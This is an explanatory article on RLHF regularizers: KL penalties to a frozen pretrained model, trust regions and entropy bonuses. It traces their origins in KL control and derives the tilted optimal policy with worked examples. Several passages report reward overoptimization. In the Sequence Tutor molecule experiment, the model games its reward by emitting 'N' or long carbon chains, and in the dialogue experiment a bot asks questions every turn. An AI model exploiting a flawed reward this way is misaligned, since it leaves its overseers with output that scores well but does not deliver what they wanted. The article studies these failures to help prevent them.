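# KL penalties to a fixed prior, trust regions and entropy bonuses: three regularizers in reinforcement learning from human feedback

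## Policies, divergences and three terms in one training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its output. People compare responses, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and an optimizer then changes the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the separate model. The score only approximates what people want, and optimizing it without restraint tends to produce strange text. Researchers therefore add terms to the training objective that restrain the language model. One term penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, saved before this training began. Another limits how much any single update can change the model. A third rewards the model for keeping its outputs random.

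All three regularizers can be written using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and writers mix them up. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy a "trust-region penalty", although that name normally refers to the limit on single updates. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote that the same penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus", a name usually given to the term that rewards randomness. Both descriptions have some basis because the formulas resemble each other. But the three terms affect training in different ways, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

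### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of that response. For example, if a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the model produces it one time in ten. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, a distribution over actions is called a policy. A pretrained language model is therefore already a policy, with responses as its actions, before it receives any rewards. Ziegler and colleagues started their training from such a model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

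RLHF is simpler than most reinforcement learning. A robot's actions, for example, change the situation in which it must act next. In RLHF, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, prompts come from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the response usually has no influence on the next prompt. One prompt and one response therefore make a complete episode. A language model also starts out fluent, whereas a robot's policy tends to start out random, so the language model's starting policy is worth staying close to.

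### Rewards and reward models

A reward is a number attached to a response. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so RLHF uses a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The reward model is trained on human comparisons because, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports, people compared behaviors far more consistently than they scored them.

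Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses to the same prompt and asked for the best one. Their reward model r scores each response, and the predicted probability that a response wins is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first response wins with probability 0.48. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the researchers normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the pretrained model's responses. The scale matters because every regularizing term has a coefficient that weighs it against the reward, and doubling all rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving all of these coefficients.

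The score is an imperfect stand-in for quality, partly because the labels are noisy. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the paper's authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Also, if the labelers saw only the pretrained model's responses, the scores for very different responses are extrapolations. Overoptimization means raising the measured reward past the point where true quality stops improving or falls. Its symptoms, according to Lambert, include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

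### One turn of the training loop

Training repeats a short cycle.

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The software keeps the probabilities that the policy gave to those responses, so that this version, π_old, remains available for comparison.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores each response. The software then converts the score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. A common recipe, and the one that Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, use, draws sixteen responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation.
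3. **Update.** The optimizer changes the model's parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so. The new policy then takes the place of π_old, and the cycle starts again.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, takes several optimization steps on each batch before collecting fresh samples. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, reported that doing this with the plain objective often causes "destructively large policy updates". The samples came from π_old, so they become a poorer guide as the policy moves away from it.

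For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes in batches of 1,024, or just under 2,000 iterations of the training loop. The previous policy changed at every iteration, but they compared the policy being trained against the same pretrained model throughout.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a distribution is:

H(p) = − Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over all outcomes y, and log is the natural logarithm throughout. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With N possible outcomes, its maximum is log N, reached when all are equally likely. A fair coin has entropy log 2, about 0.693, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy of about 0.325.

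KL divergence measures how one distribution differs from another:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)]

This is the average, under p, of log p minus log q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It does not meet the definition of a distance, though people often call it one. Most obviously, swapping p and q can change its value.

Take a model that answers a yes-or-no question. Before training it answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1; call this q. After training it answers each with probability 0.5; call this p. Then

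KL(p||q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

KL(q||p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The gap widens as q becomes more lopsided. If q gives "no" a probability of only 0.01, the two figures become 1.614 and 0.637. Push that probability toward zero and KL(p||q) grows without bound, while KL(q||p) never exceeds 0.693. The reason is the averaging. Half of p's answers are "no", so KL(p||q) counts the near-impossibility of "no" under q at half weight, whereas KL(q||p) hardly counts it. A penalty on KL(policy||pretrained model) is therefore severe on responses that the policy produces often and the pretrained model almost never would. (Implementations differ in which order they use and in how they estimate the quantity from samples.)

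### One objective with all three terms

Jin and colleagues write down a training objective that has a place for each regularizer. Stripped of its averaging over tokens, it reads:

maximize E[ min( wA, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ) ] − β KL(π||π_ref) + α H(π)

Here E is an average over sampled responses, A is the advantage, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and w is the ratio π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), which equals 1 until π differs from π_old. The coefficients β and α set the strength of the last two terms.

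The clip limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 under π_old and ε is 0.2. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. The clip contains no KL divergence, but Schulman and colleagues tested it against an explicit penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, as an alternative way to limit how far the policy moves.

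The clipped ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. The β term compares it with a model frozen before training began. The entropy term implicitly compares it with the uniform distribution.

Each term can be turned on or off independently. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues set β to zero, kept the clip at 0.2, and used a nonzero α (0.001) only in their entropy-regularized baseline. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes using PPO with a KL penalty toward the supervised fine-tuned model to limit overoptimization.

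### The common template

Much of the confusion comes from a real piece of algebra. Write m for any distribution over responses and c for a positive coefficient, and consider

maximize E_π[r] − c KL(π||m)

If m is the frozen pretrained model, this is the fixed-prior penalty. If m is the previous policy, it is a trust region in penalty form. If m is the uniform distribution over N responses, then log m(y) is −log N for every response, and the definition of KL gives

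KL(π||uniform) = log N − H(π)

Since log N is a constant, subtracting c times this divergence is the same as adding an entropy bonus of c times H(π). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) treats entropy regularization as a special case of KL regularization. The uniform distribution is an odd reference policy for a language model, though, because picking each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens with equal probability produces gibberish.

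The template fits slightly less well when m is the previous policy, because Schulman and colleagues put that policy first in their divergence. This reverses the template's order but makes little difference while steps are small. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the template's order and sets m to the version of the policy that collected the data, so it needs no separate reference model.

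The three terms differ in which distribution they use as the reference m and in whether m changes during training. The pretrained model and the uniform distribution are both fixed, but only the pretrained model contains any knowledge of language. When m is the previous policy, it changes after every update to match the latest policy. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) explain in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a reference that follows the policy limits the change on each iteration without necessarily constraining the final solution, while a fixed prior shapes the solution itself, in effect by reweighting the prior toward high reward.

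The formula alone does not show which policy the KL term is measured from. In the original DeepSeekMath work on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the objective above, the term penalized divergence from a fixed reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which the same term, with β at 0.04, penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the latest samples. The models in those runs were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained reference.

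### Four responses to one prompt

A small example makes the differences possible to calculate. Imagine a prompt with only four possible responses.

| Response | Pretrained probability | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.049 | 1 |
| D | 0.001 | 3 |

A is the pretrained model's usual answer and has a reward of 0. B and C have the same reward, but B is about five times as likely under the pretrained model, so any difference in how a regularizer treats them comes only from their pretrained probabilities. D is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. The pretrained policy's average reward is 0.302, while a policy that maximized measured reward without a regularizer would produce D every time, for a reward of 3. D is rare under the pretrained model, but 1,024 samples have a 64% chance of including it at least once.

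At the start of training the policy equals both the pretrained model and the previous policy, so its divergence from each is zero. Its divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.635. Now suppose that many updates have gone by. The previous policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05, and the latest update changes these to 0.28, 0.50, 0.16 and 0.06. (These figures are invented, and do not solve any of the three objectives.)

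| Choice of m | Probabilities of A, B, C, D under m | Divergence of the updated policy from m |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.049, 0.001 | 0.525 |
| Previous policy | 0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.221 |

The policy is closer to the uniform distribution than it was when training began, which counts as an improvement by that measure, even though part of the change comes from giving more probability to the bad answer, D. The policy has barely changed from the previous one, and the ratio for D, 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, just reaches the limit of a clip at 0.2. But D is now sixty times as likely as it was under the pretrained model, and it contributes 0.246 of the total divergence of 0.525 from that model.

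## How KL control came to use three different priors

The choice between a frozen model, the previous policy and the uniform distribution predates RLHF. It goes back to KL control, a branch of control theory that penalizes steering a system and measures the amount of steering by KL divergence. The first papers used the system's behavior without steering as the reference for this measurement. A program that learns to choose actions often has no such default behavior, so the researchers who brought KL control into reinforcement learning had to pick a reference distribution, usually called the prior, and they picked different ones.

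### The price of steering

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, from the mid-2000s, considers a system that moves at random among a finite number of states. Without control, it goes from state i to state j with probability p_ij. A controller can multiply each of these probabilities by a positive factor, exp(u_j), as long as the probabilities from each state still add up to 1. Each step has a cost that depends on the current state, plus a cost equal to the KL divergence of the controlled probabilities from the uncontrolled ones.

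Todorov interprets the KL cost as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price u_j for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. Suppose a walker steps left or right with equal probability, and the controller wants it to go right nine times in ten. The price for right is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588, and the price for left is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The average payment is 0.368, which is the KL divergence found earlier for the same two distributions. No price can make possible a step that the uncontrolled system never takes, because prices only rescale the original probabilities, and zero rescaled is zero.

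This cost makes the best controller easy to write down. If v(j) is the lowest expected total cost from state j onward, the best probability of moving from i to j is proportional to

p_ij exp(−v(j))

If the state on the right has a future cost one unit lower than the state on the left, the walker should go right with probability 0.731. This problem doesn't require a search over actions at every state, as ordinary control problems do, and the equation for exp(−v) becomes linear, which explains the paper's title.

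The uncontrolled behavior matters less when the other costs are large relative to the KL cost. Todorov showed this with shortest paths through a grid, using a random walk as the uncontrolled behavior and a fixed cost for each step before the destination. With a cost of 50 per step, the method recovered the exact path lengths after rounding. With a cost of 1, the KL cost was large enough to inflate the computed lengths.

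Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the same idea to whole trajectories. Let q be the distribution over trajectories without control, p the distribution with control, and R the cost of a trajectory. The controller minimizes KL(p||q) plus the average of R under p, and the solution is

p(trajectory) = q(trajectory) exp(−R(trajectory)) / Z

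where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finding the best controller thus becomes a problem of computing probabilities, for which statisticians already had many methods.

One of their examples is a hunting game on a five-by-five grid. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone for a small reward, or meet at a stag for a larger one. Without control, each hunter wanders at random. A parameter λ divides the rewards, so raising it acts like raising the coefficient β on a KL penalty. At λ = 10 the KL penalty dominated and each hunter went for a hare, while at λ = 0.1 they met at the stag.

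Kappen and colleagues call q the free dynamics, and Todorov (2014), in later lecture notes, calls it the passive dynamics. Both names suit a physical system, which has dynamics even when nobody acts on it. But Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) pointed out in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* that the theory fits physical systems badly, because it assumes that the controller can produce any transition probabilities. A motor command can shift the expected position of a robot arm, but it cannot reduce the random noise in the arm's movement, and the formula may require less noise than the arm has.

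Language models do not have this problem because the state is the text so far, and the chosen token fully determines the next state. A policy over tokens therefore sets the transition probabilities directly, as Todorov's controller does.

### Ψ-learning: each solution becomes the next prior

Rawlik and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing policies instead of physical movements. The same physics applies under either policy, so it cancels out of the KL divergence and leaves only the difference between the new policy and a prior policy. They then solved the problem repeatedly, starting with a prior that gives every action some probability. Each round finds the policy that minimizes cost plus KL divergence from the current prior, and that policy becomes the prior for the next round.

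For a single decision, each round multiplies the current probability of an action by the exponential of minus its scaled cost, and renormalizes:

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(−η cost(a))

Suppose a policy takes a habitual action with probability 0.9, at a cost of 1, and a better action with probability 0.1, at no cost. With η = 1, the first round raises the probability of the better action to 0.232. The second round uses this updated policy as its prior and raises the probability to 0.451. It reaches 0.943 after five rounds and approaches 1 with further rounds. If the prior had stayed fixed, every round would have given 0.232. The KL term limits each step, but the initial habit eventually stops affecting the policy. Rawlik and colleagues prove that the expected cost falls to the minimum of the original problem without the KL term.

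Ψ-learning is the version of this procedure that learns from experience. The name comes from *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, which the same three researchers adapted from a PhD progress report of May 2010. Ψ-learning stores a number Ψ for each action in each state, and the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). Each update sets Ψ to the action's log-probability under the old policy, plus the reward, plus an estimate of what comes later. Because this log-probability is added at every update, the values for inferior actions fall toward minus infinity. In Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward (or cost) of each action, the values settle at finite numbers even for bad actions.

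### G-learning: a uniform prior

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) tries to fix a fault in Q-learning. When costs are noisy, the estimates for some actions will be too low by chance. Q-learning picks the action with the lowest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated, and it needs later experience to correct the error.

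Their remedy, G-learning, adds a cost for departing from a simple random policy ρ. The best policy is then proportional to ρ(a) exp(−βG(a)), where G estimates the future cost of an action, including future KL costs. (Their β multiplies the cost, so a large β means a weak penalty, the reverse of its meaning in RLHF.)

Fox and colleagues advise choosing a prior ρ that represents "all of our prior knowledge, but nothing more". For example, someone who knows that walking into walls is usually a mistake can give those moves a low probability without forbidding them. A wrong prior can slow learning. In their experiments, they assumed no prior knowledge and made ρ uniform, which turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the better of the two actions in the example above would get probability 0.731.

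G-learning also weakened the penalty during training, by raising β in proportion to the number of updates. The penalty was therefore strong while the estimates were poor and weaker as they improved. By the end, G-learning was close to ordinary Q-learning. On an eight-by-eight grid with noisy costs, averaged over 100 runs, it had less bias, smaller errors and better policies than Q-learning, Ψ-learning and the other methods tested.

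A second experiment shows that a uniform prior favors routes where random steps do little harm. The agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff, and the shortest route ran along the edge. Q-learning learned that route and sometimes fell when it tried a random move. G-learning stayed farther from the edge early in learning. Near the edge, a safe policy has to rule out stepping downward, which is a large departure from uniform. Farther away, the policy can stay close to uniform with little risk of falling.

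Fox and colleagues already distinguished a fixed prior from a moving one. Their method, G-learning, measures KL divergence from a prior that never changes, whereas related methods such as Ψ-learning measure it from the previous policy. They traced the difference to one term in the update rules. G-learning subtracts the old value of the chosen action, while Ψ-learning subtracts a quantity computed from all actions in the state. Ψ-learning's term drives the probability of inferior actions toward zero. If early noise makes a good action look bad, Ψ-learning later has to reverse that penalty.

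### Sequence Tutor: a frozen trained model

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used a prior learned from data, unlike the first two. They trained a neural network to predict the next item in a sequence and froze a copy of it. They then trained a second copy with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for diverging from the frozen one.

Jaques and colleagues explain in their related work section that the original Ψ-learning uses the policy from the previous iteration as its prior and solves the original problem through cautious updates. The original G-learning uses a simple uniform prior to counter errors in the value estimates. Jaques and colleagues borrowed both update rules but replaced both priors with the trained model. In their results, "Ψ" and "G" therefore refer to the update rules, and both use the same frozen network as the prior.

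Jaques and colleagues kept the prior in place throughout training. Earlier work on text had mostly used pretraining only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which could then overwrite what the model had learned. That is acceptable if the reward describes the task completely, but Jaques and colleagues had only partial rewards, such as a list of rules for melodies, and relied on the pretrained model for everything the rules left out.

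Their objective adds up the following quantity over the items in a sequence:

r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

Here r is the task reward, p is the frozen model, π is the policy, a is the next item and s is the sequence so far. The last two terms average to minus the KL divergence, so maximizing the whole expression is the same as maximizing the reward minus c times the KL divergence. In RLHF, c corresponds to β.

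The researchers tried three ways of optimizing it.

- **Q** runs ordinary Q-learning with r/c + log p(a|s) as the reward. It leaves out −log π(a|s).
- **Ψ** keeps all three terms. Where Q-learning looks ahead to the single best next action, Ψ combines all of them, and its policy is proportional to exp(Ψ).
- **G** also keeps all three terms, but its network learns only the part that the frozen model does not supply. Its policy is proportional to p(a|s) exp(G).

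The term missing from Q is the entropy term, since the average of −log π under π is the entropy of π. Leaving it out matters more than it may seem to, because

E_π[log p] = −KL(π||p) − H(π)

Rewarding log p alone therefore penalizes KL divergence and entropy together. Suppose the four responses in the earlier example, with pretrained probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.049 and 0.001, all have the same task reward. The full KL penalty is then lowest when the policy reproduces those probabilities, while the log-prior reward is highest when the policy always gives the most likely response. Jaques and colleagues partly worked around this by sampling from the finished Q model with probabilities based on its learned values, instead of always choosing the action with the highest value. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post from the Google Brain team where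 Jaques developed the first version, says that the missing entropy term led the team to try Ψ and G.

### Melodies

The first experiment used melodies from 30,000 songs. The original model was a small recurrent network that read a sequence one note at a time and chose among 38 actions at each step. It predicted held-out notes with 92% accuracy, but the melodies it generated were dull, with many rests and long runs of the same note.

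The reward came from rules in a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. Among other things, melodies should stay in key, start on the key's home note, move back after a large leap, contain motifs (bars with at least three different notes), and avoid playing a note more than four times in a row. Each excessive repeat lowered the reward by 100 points, while a unique highest or lowest note raised it by only 3. The results below come from 100,000 melodies per model and use c = 0.5, which the researchers chose because they liked how the melodies sounded.

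| Measure | Original model | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Correlation of melody with itself one beat later | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
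| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

All three methods nearly eliminated excessive repetition, which carried the heaviest penalty. Q and Ψ also did better than the original model on most of the other rules. G did worse than the original on several of them, and more than a quarter of its notes were out of key.

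G's poor results are little evidence against its prior. G is Ψ with log p subtracted, so with perfect learning the two would arrive at the same policy, and the gap must come from how well the networks learned. Jaques and colleagues suggest that G's melodies still contained runs of repeated notes because its policy directly multiplies in the probabilities of the frozen model, which strongly favored repetition. G also stayed closest to the original model, but earned slightly lower reward.

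The researchers collected 192 ratings from online workers, who compared pairs of melodies, to test whether the rules had improved the music. Listeners preferred all three tuned models to the original, and preferred Q and Ψ to G. Q and Ψ did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no evidence that the entropy term improved the melodies, though sampling from Q may have restored much of the variety that its objective discouraged.

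### What the starting weights did not preserve

The most informative comparison for RLHF is a fourth run, which started from the same pretrained weights as the others but was trained on the music rules alone, with no log p term in its reward. Over training, the average log-probability of its notes under the original model fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. This is almost exactly 1/38, the probability each note would get from a model that spread its predictions evenly over all 38 actions. The policy had learned to earn reward from the rules, so it was not random, but it had lost most of its resemblance to real songs.

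So starting from pretrained weights did not keep the policy close to them, because nothing in the reward penalized moving away. The three runs that used the frozen model also drifted at first, since they had to in order to follow the rules, but they kept a higher log-probability than the run without it, even after three million training steps.

The experiment used one small network with a hand-written reward, so it doesn't show how far a large language model would drift in a much shorter run. After a few updates, a policy may still resemble its starting point only because training stopped early. But the experiment does rule out the idea that starting from a pretrained model is itself a form of KL penalty.

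### Molecules

The second experiment applied the method to chemistry. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a sequence model can propose new molecules, but many of the strings it produces don't describe a possible molecule. The reward favored valid strings, ease of synthesis, a standard score of similarity to known drugs (QED), and logP, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in a fatty solvent compared with water.

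The researchers soon found that the model could exploit this reward by producing the single-letter molecule "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…", which has an unrealistically high logP. They added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for carbon runs longer than any in the data. For the final training they set c to 2.85, which made the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward than in the music experiment's formula, although the two reward scales are not comparable.

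| Measure | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean QED (higher is better) | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean synthesis penalty (closer to zero is better) | −2.77 | −1.79 |

(The text says that the tuned model used Ψ, while the column of results carries the heading Q.)

Validity rose modestly and logP doubled, but the molecules became less like drugs. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the tuned model favoring simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which are more likely to be valid and score well on logP and synthesis. Carbon is very common in the training data, so the frozen model gives it a high probability and the KL penalty does little to discourage it. A KL penalty to a frozen prior discourages outputs that the original model rarely produces, so it offers much less protection when the reward overrates something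 that model already produces often.

### From melodies to dialogue and RLHF

Two years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used the same objective for chatbots. The rewards came mostly from how people had responded in recorded conversations: whether their messages were cheerful, how much they typed, and whether they laughed. The bots also received reward for asking questions. Training used a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges, with no new conversations until it ended.

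The researchers again compared a run with a frozen prior to one that only started from pretrained weights, and the second drifted quickly and continuously from the pretrained model. It learned to ask a question every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The bots trained with the prior wrote plausible English and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters scored each bot on five seven-point scales, and the totals were 11.91 for the bot without the prior, 13.98 for KL-regularized Q-learning and 14.67 for Ψ.

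Part of the drift here arose because the model learned only from recorded data, unlike the model in the music experiment. Such a model can overestimate the value of words that rarely appear in the data, and it cannot try those words to check its estimates. The tuned bots drew better reactions from users than the frozen model did, by the researchers' measures, but raters did not judge their quality to be higher.

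The dialogue paper also shows how the terms became confused. It uses the name KL control for trust region policy optimization, which stays near the previous policy; G-learning, which it describes as using a uniform prior; and Sequence Tutor, which uses a trained model. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a review of the field, likewise treats KL control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as different names for the same basic framework and objective.

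The dialogue paper calls the −log π term "analogous to entropy regularization", and within months Ziegler and colleagues described their KL penalty in similar words. They cite Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers as the source of their constraint to the pretrained model. They kept the frozen prior, but used a reward model instead of hand-written rewards and PPO instead of Q-learning.

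## A KL penalty to a fixed pretrained policy changes the optimum

Because the prior stays fixed during training, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has an exact formula. This policy, the tilted policy, gives each response its pretrained probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Kappen and colleagues' solution for trajectories has the same form, with costs in place of rewards.

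### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and write π_ref for the frozen model. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The useful step is to write the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β). Everything then fits into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) )]

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to 1. They generally don't, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

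π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing each product with Z π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

Z depends on the prior, the rewards and β, but not on π, so training can only affect the last term. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum, with a score of β log Z. The rewards need an upper bound, or Z could be infinite. With many prompts, each has its own Z and tilted policy.

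Maximizing the whole objective minimizes divergence from the tilted policy π*, even though the penalty itself measures divergence from the prior. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this also holds for a model that cannot represent π* exactly. The optimum for such a model is the policy with the smallest KL(π||π*) among those it can represent.

Here is the calculation for the four-response example, with β = 1:

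| Response | Pretrained probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.457 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.443 |
| C | 0.049 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| D | 0.001 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

The products add up to Z = 1.533. The average reward rises from 0.302 to 0.570, at a KL divergence of 0.142 from the pretrained policy, so the objective is 0.427, which is log Z. Other policies score lower. The pretrained policy scores 0.302. The invented policy from the earlier example (0.28, 0.50, 0.16, 0.06) has a higher average reward, 0.84, but its divergence of 0.525 lowers its score to 0.315. A policy that always produces D gets a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 1000, or 6.908, for a score of −3.908.

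### What follows from the formula

A perfect optimizer would still end up with a stochastic policy. Every response that the pretrained model might produce keeps some probability, even A, which has the lowest reward. Reducing A's probability to zero would raise the average reward, but it would raise the penalty by more.

As in Todorov's problem, anything with zero probability under the prior stays at zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros rarely matter, but very small probabilities do. A response that is ten times less likely than another under the prior needs 2.3β more reward to be equally likely under the optimal policy, and each further factor of ten adds another 2.3β.

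The formula also doesn't depend on the starting weights or the number of training steps. Longer training can bring the policy closer to π*, but it doesn't move π*. With Rawlik and colleagues' moving prior, the initial policy's influence eventually disappears, but with a fixed prior, a policy that reaches π* gives A a probability of 0.457 however long training continues.

### Strong and weak penalties

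Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 and the policy stays close to the prior. When β is very small, even a slight advantage in reward outweighs any difference in prior probability.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from pretrained |
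|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.678 | 0.268 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.324 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.443 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.570 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.558 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 1.032 | 0.867 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.015 | 0.905 | 2.807 | 6.035 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6.908 |

The overrated response D becomes more likely than B once β falls below about 0.36. B remains about five times as likely as C in every row except the last, because B and C have the same reward and the penalty preserves their original ratio.

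Suppose someone corrects the reward model so that D scores 0. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 0.836 for B and 0.164 for C, which is the pretrained policy restricted to the highest-reward responses. But when β is exactly zero, every mixture of B and C is optimal because they all have the same average reward.

Dymetman works this out for binary rewards, where a checker marks each response correct (1) or incorrect (0). If the pretrained model is correct a fraction a of the time, the tilted policy is correct a fraction

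a exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a exp(1/β))

of the time. To be correct 90% of the time, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23, while one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45. The same β can therefore be a strict penalty for one model and a loose one for another.

The tilted policy's guaranteed randomness can also be very small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the prior does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But at β = 0.1 in the example above, A, B and C have a combined probability of less than one in a million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coefficient such as 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's prior odds against its rival by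 about 22,000.

### The objective in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty by changing the reward. Their PPO runs maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

where ρ is their name for the fixed prior. The second term averages to a cost of β times the KL divergence, but for a single response it can be a cost or a bonus, depending on whether the policy has made that response more or less likely than it was under ρ. At the optimum, all responses have the same modified reward. In the four-response example with β = 1, A gets 0 − log(0.457/0.70) = 0.427, and D gets 3 − log(0.0131/0.001), which is also 0.427. Shifting a little more probability toward either one would gain nothing.

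"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid. In the style tasks, it also helps define the task. Labelers judged only style, such as whether a continuation was positive and happy, and the researchers relied on the prior to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last purpose requires a term that shapes the finished policy, because the reward does not measure coherence.

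The prior was a modified version of the pretrained model. For the style tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books. In all experiments they also lowered the model's temperature, dividing the scores behind its token probabilities by 0.7, or by 0.5 for news summaries. If the only two possible tokens had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 would change these to 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature of 0.5 would change them to 0.94 and 0.06. Even an infinitely strong penalty would therefore have left the policy less random than the original model.

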